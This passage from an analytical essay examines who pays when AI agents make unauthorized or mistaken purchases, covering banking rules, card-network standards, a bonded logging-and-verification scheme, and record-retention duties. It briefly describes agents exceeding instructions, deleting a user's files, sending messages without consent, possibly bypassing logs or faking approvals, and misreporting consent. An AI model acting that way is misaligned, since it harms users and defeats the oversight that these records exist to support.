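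The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, says the existing protections have "an uncertain application" to payments by agents. One reason for doubt is that the exception in Regulation E refers to a "person" with access, and software isn't a person. But that may not help the customer, because if the agent is only a tool, the transfer may count as the customer's own. A customer probably has a better case if a thief hijacked the agent, because the regulation's commentary treats transfers by a person who obtained access through fraud as unauthorized.

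A buyer who paid by credit card can also dispute a *billing error*, which includes a charge for goods he didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. In the EU, the current Payment Services Directive also separates unauthorized payments from mistaken ones. A bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. If a customer approves a payment but enters the wrong account number, the bank only has to make reasonable efforts to recover the money.

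GLEIF (2026), a foundation that oversees identification codes for companies, argues that existing law can allocate liability and that what is missing is practical proof of delegated authority. This is only partly right, because better proof would help the shirt buyer against the agent's provider but, under the debit-card rule, might not help him against his bank.

### What banks and card networks said in autumn 2026

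In September, six banks called for an auditable record of what the customer asked an agent to do, what authority the customer gave it, and what happened before and after payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). This is close to the chain of evidence that Luitel describes. At the same time, KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reports that Bank of America, Capital One, ING and others warned customers that they may have to pay if they authorize an agent to buy and it misunderstands.

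Many banks can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's actions in an account, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. The agents usually log in with the customer's password, which most banks forbid even if the customer agrees. Several large US banks have restricted outside agents, and most are moving toward letting them view accounts but not act on them. The restrictions should prevent some irreversible payments. They also mean that a customer who shares a password anyway has already broken the bank's rules when a dispute begins.

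People disagree about whether customers should pay for an AI agent's mistakes. *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney wants AI providers to bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. California is examining whether major banks unfairly shift losses to customers who let agents into their accounts, according to *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026). American Express is the only credit card provider that covers incorrect purchases by AI, according to *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (Kiplinger), though the article relies mainly on the chief executive of one company.

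Card networks have concentrated on evidence. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* explains that Mastercard designed its Verifiable Intent format to attach proof of what the customer approved to the transaction, which should make disputes faster to resolve. Mastercard, Visa and Ant International have also proposed shared principles for identifying agents, but Electronic Payments International notes that each company would still make its own decisions. A merchant could therefore know which agent placed an order without knowing who pays if the order was wrong.

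The New York attorney's position seems the best starting point. The provider can make its agent obey "do not buy" more cheaply than a bank can detect a violation afterwards, and the customer often can't prevent one.

### Putting money behind a promise

At present, the provider may owe the user very little. Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions, and that the evidence often sits with the company that faces the claim. Their system, Verifiable Agent Insurance, works as follows:

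1. The provider makes a promise that software can test, such as "no destructive action without permission". It sets a fixed payout and deposits money in a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that releases funds under preset conditions.
2. Software records each of the agent's tool calls and each permission decision. After every entry, it signs a hash of the log so far and sends it to the user.
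3. A user who suspects a broken promise files a claim and posts a bond.
4. The provider has three days to send the log to an independent verifier, who compares it with the hashes and tests the promise.
5. If the agent broke the promise, the user receives the payout and gets the bond back. Otherwise the provider keeps the bond.

Recording permissions as structured data raised the system's detection rate from 63.6% to 79.8%. The entire gain came from one benchmark that simulates airline and retail customer service, where detection rose from 18% to 60%. Before the change, the benchmark's software stored a customer's approval only as a sentence in the conversation. A program that tests tool calls can't reliably determine whether "yes, go ahead" approved the current call or the previous one. The new software requested approval of the exact call and stored the answer with it.

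Poorly structured records also hurt honest providers by causing false alarms, which occurred in 7.4% of clean runs with the new software. In one case, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and included her address in the message. The system treated the email as a violation because the address wasn't on its list of permitted recipients. Similar problems with free text caused 15 of the 22 false alarms. The rates are rough because, in two of the three benchmarks, three language models decided by majority vote which runs contained violations. They agreed with human reviewers on 51 of the 60 runs that both checked.

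Users still have to trust the provider to install the recording software everywhere the agent can act, and to make sure the agent can't bypass it or fake an approval. If the log is false from the start, later checks won't reveal that. The log can also show whether the user approved a shell command, but not which files the command deleted.

Users who hold the signed hashes don't have to trust the provider to keep the log afterwards. Hua and colleagues tested this by having the provider delete a forbidden file change from its records before it published the final hash. The user won the claim only when they had the signed hashes.

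### Should a missing record count against the provider?

In Verifiable Agent Insurance, the user wins a dispute if the provider's log is missing or doesn't match the hashes. Existing law varies. Washington's medical consent statute doesn't let patients use a missing form as evidence that they didn't consent. The EU's data protection law is stricter and requires a company that relies on someone's consent to process their data to be able to demonstrate that consent.

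Courts have long been suspicious of people who withhold evidence. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and wouldn't return them. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them. US federal courts are now more lenient about lost electronic data. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a jury may presume that the data was unfavorable only if the party that lost it meant to deprive the other side of it.

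The stricter approach suits agents better. A doctor and a patient can both testify about their conversation, but often nobody watched the agent act, so the log may be the only evidence. The provider also controls whether the log survives. If users lost whenever it was missing, a provider with a damaging log would benefit from losing it, and users could rarely prove the loss was deliberate. Keeping the log also adds little delay or expense. In Hua and colleagues' tests, recording and signing added less than 80 milliseconds per tool call and cost under one cent per session.

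A rule like this invites false claims, since a dishonest user wins whenever the log happens to be gone. The bond discourages them. Let f be the chance that a log is missing, P the payout and b the bond. On average, a false claim earns the user

f × P − (1 − f) × b

If one log in a thousand is missing and the payout is $5,150, a bond of about $5 is enough to make false claims unprofitable. Errors by the verifier are a bigger problem. If it wrongly upheld 7.4% of unfounded claims, the bond would have to be about $410, which many honest users couldn't spare. It would be better to keep the bond small and have a person review large claims before anyone pays.

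Users could also trick their own agents into breaking a promise and then collect the payout. Hua and colleagues accept this risk because an agent should keep its promises even when someone tries to manipulate it. But that is a poor reason to let the user profit, so the payout should cover only the user's actual loss, and the user should return any gains.

The cost of deposits is harder to reduce. To cover 100 simultaneous claims of $5,000 each, a provider would have to lock up $500,000. The researchers haven't worked out how large the deposit should be. A dishonest provider could also stage violations in its own sessions and pay the deposit back to itself before real users claim it.

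On balance, a missing record should count against whoever had the duty to keep it, but other evidence should be able to overturn this presumption. If the provider has lost its log but Mara's phone still holds her signed approval, she shouldn't win the dispute. The presumption shouldn't affect a homeowner who never had a duty to keep the log. Mara also shouldn't lose just because she has replaced her phone and no longer has her copy.

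### How long to keep consent records

Companies that lose disputes over missing records will want to keep everything forever. Mara's records show which card she uses, when she will be away from home, and possibly that her father needs an operation. The time limits for different claims give a better guide:

| Claim or duty | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Claim under Verifiable Agent Insurance | Normally 30 days after the session's final hash |
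| US credit card billing error | 60 days after the card issuer sends the statement |
| Unauthorized payment in the EU | 13 months after the payment |
| Bank's duty to keep evidence of compliance with Regulation E | Two years |
| Ordinary contract claim in England | Six years |

Thirty days is too short for a holiday booking. If Mara pays on May 4, the period ends about five weeks before she sees the house.

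The provider should keep the signed record, with the price, terms, times and hashes, until the last realistic claim expires. It can delete the full message much sooner if Mara has her own copy to check against the hash. Once a dispute starts, nobody should delete anything relevant to it. EU law lets companies refuse a request to erase data they need for a legal claim. If the provider deleted a record on schedule, after the deadline for claims, its absence shouldn't count against the provider.

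Verifiable Agent Insurance keeps logs off the blockchain and publishes only their hashes, which nobody can delete later. When the retention period ends, a developer should therefore destroy the random salt that went into each hash, so that the remaining hash reveals nothing about Mara. Companies can also link a person's activities through any code they share, so Luitel's task reference should be new for each task and visible only to the companies involved.

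### Mara disputes the $5,150

When the price of the lake house rose, the software noticed and stopped the payment. Suppose instead that the payment went through. Mara sees $5,150 on her card statement and says she never approved that price. The result should depend on what the records contain:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Her signed approval for $5,000, and nothing for $5,150 | She wins |
| The same, plus a note by the agent that she accepted the increase | She wins, because the agent's own account isn't evidence of her consent |
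| A second approval, for $5,150, signed at 2:50 p.m. | She probably loses, unless she can show that the screen displayed a different price |
| Her signed approval for any price up to $6,000 | She loses on the price, because the payment was within her limit |
| No record, because the provider lost its log | She wins, unless other evidence shows that she agreed |

A fair process should reach these results, but her bank may not. If she paid by debit card, the bank may reply that she gave the agent access. If she paid by credit card, she could report a billing error in writing within 60 days, though the issuer may decide that the agent had apparent authority.

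Section 10 of UETA might help Mara against the booking site. If two parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting changes or errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of a change that the other would have detected by following it too. Comparing the hash in Mara's mandate with the hash of the latest offer looks like such a procedure. If the site skipped the comparison, she could try to cancel the booking. But the section covers only changes and errors in transmission, and the site could reply that the owner had actually raised the price.

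The amount Mara should get back depends on what she would have done at the higher price. If she still wants the house, she has lost $150. If she would have turned it down, she should be able to recover the full $5,150, but only by giving up the booking. The owner did nothing wrong and may have turned other guests away, so the agent's provider should pay, minus whatever the owner gets by letting the house to someone else. If the site accepted a mandate that didn't match its own offer, it should share the cost.

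### When money can't repair the loss

Mara's case is easy to settle because money can restore exactly what she lost. A payout can't recover the files that Codex deleted from Shumer's home directory, or make a client forget a salary list. It still gives the provider a reason to prevent such losses, but any amount is somewhat arbitrary, and a rich company may treat it as a cost of doing business.

In these cases, the person may need the log more urgently than the money. With a list of deleted files, a recovery service knows what to look for, and the list is most useful before new data overwrites the old. The person can use a list of recipients to ask them to delete a message sent without consent. If the agent sends Mara's angry midnight message to her brother without her consent, the provider should tell her immediately, so she can call him before he reads it.
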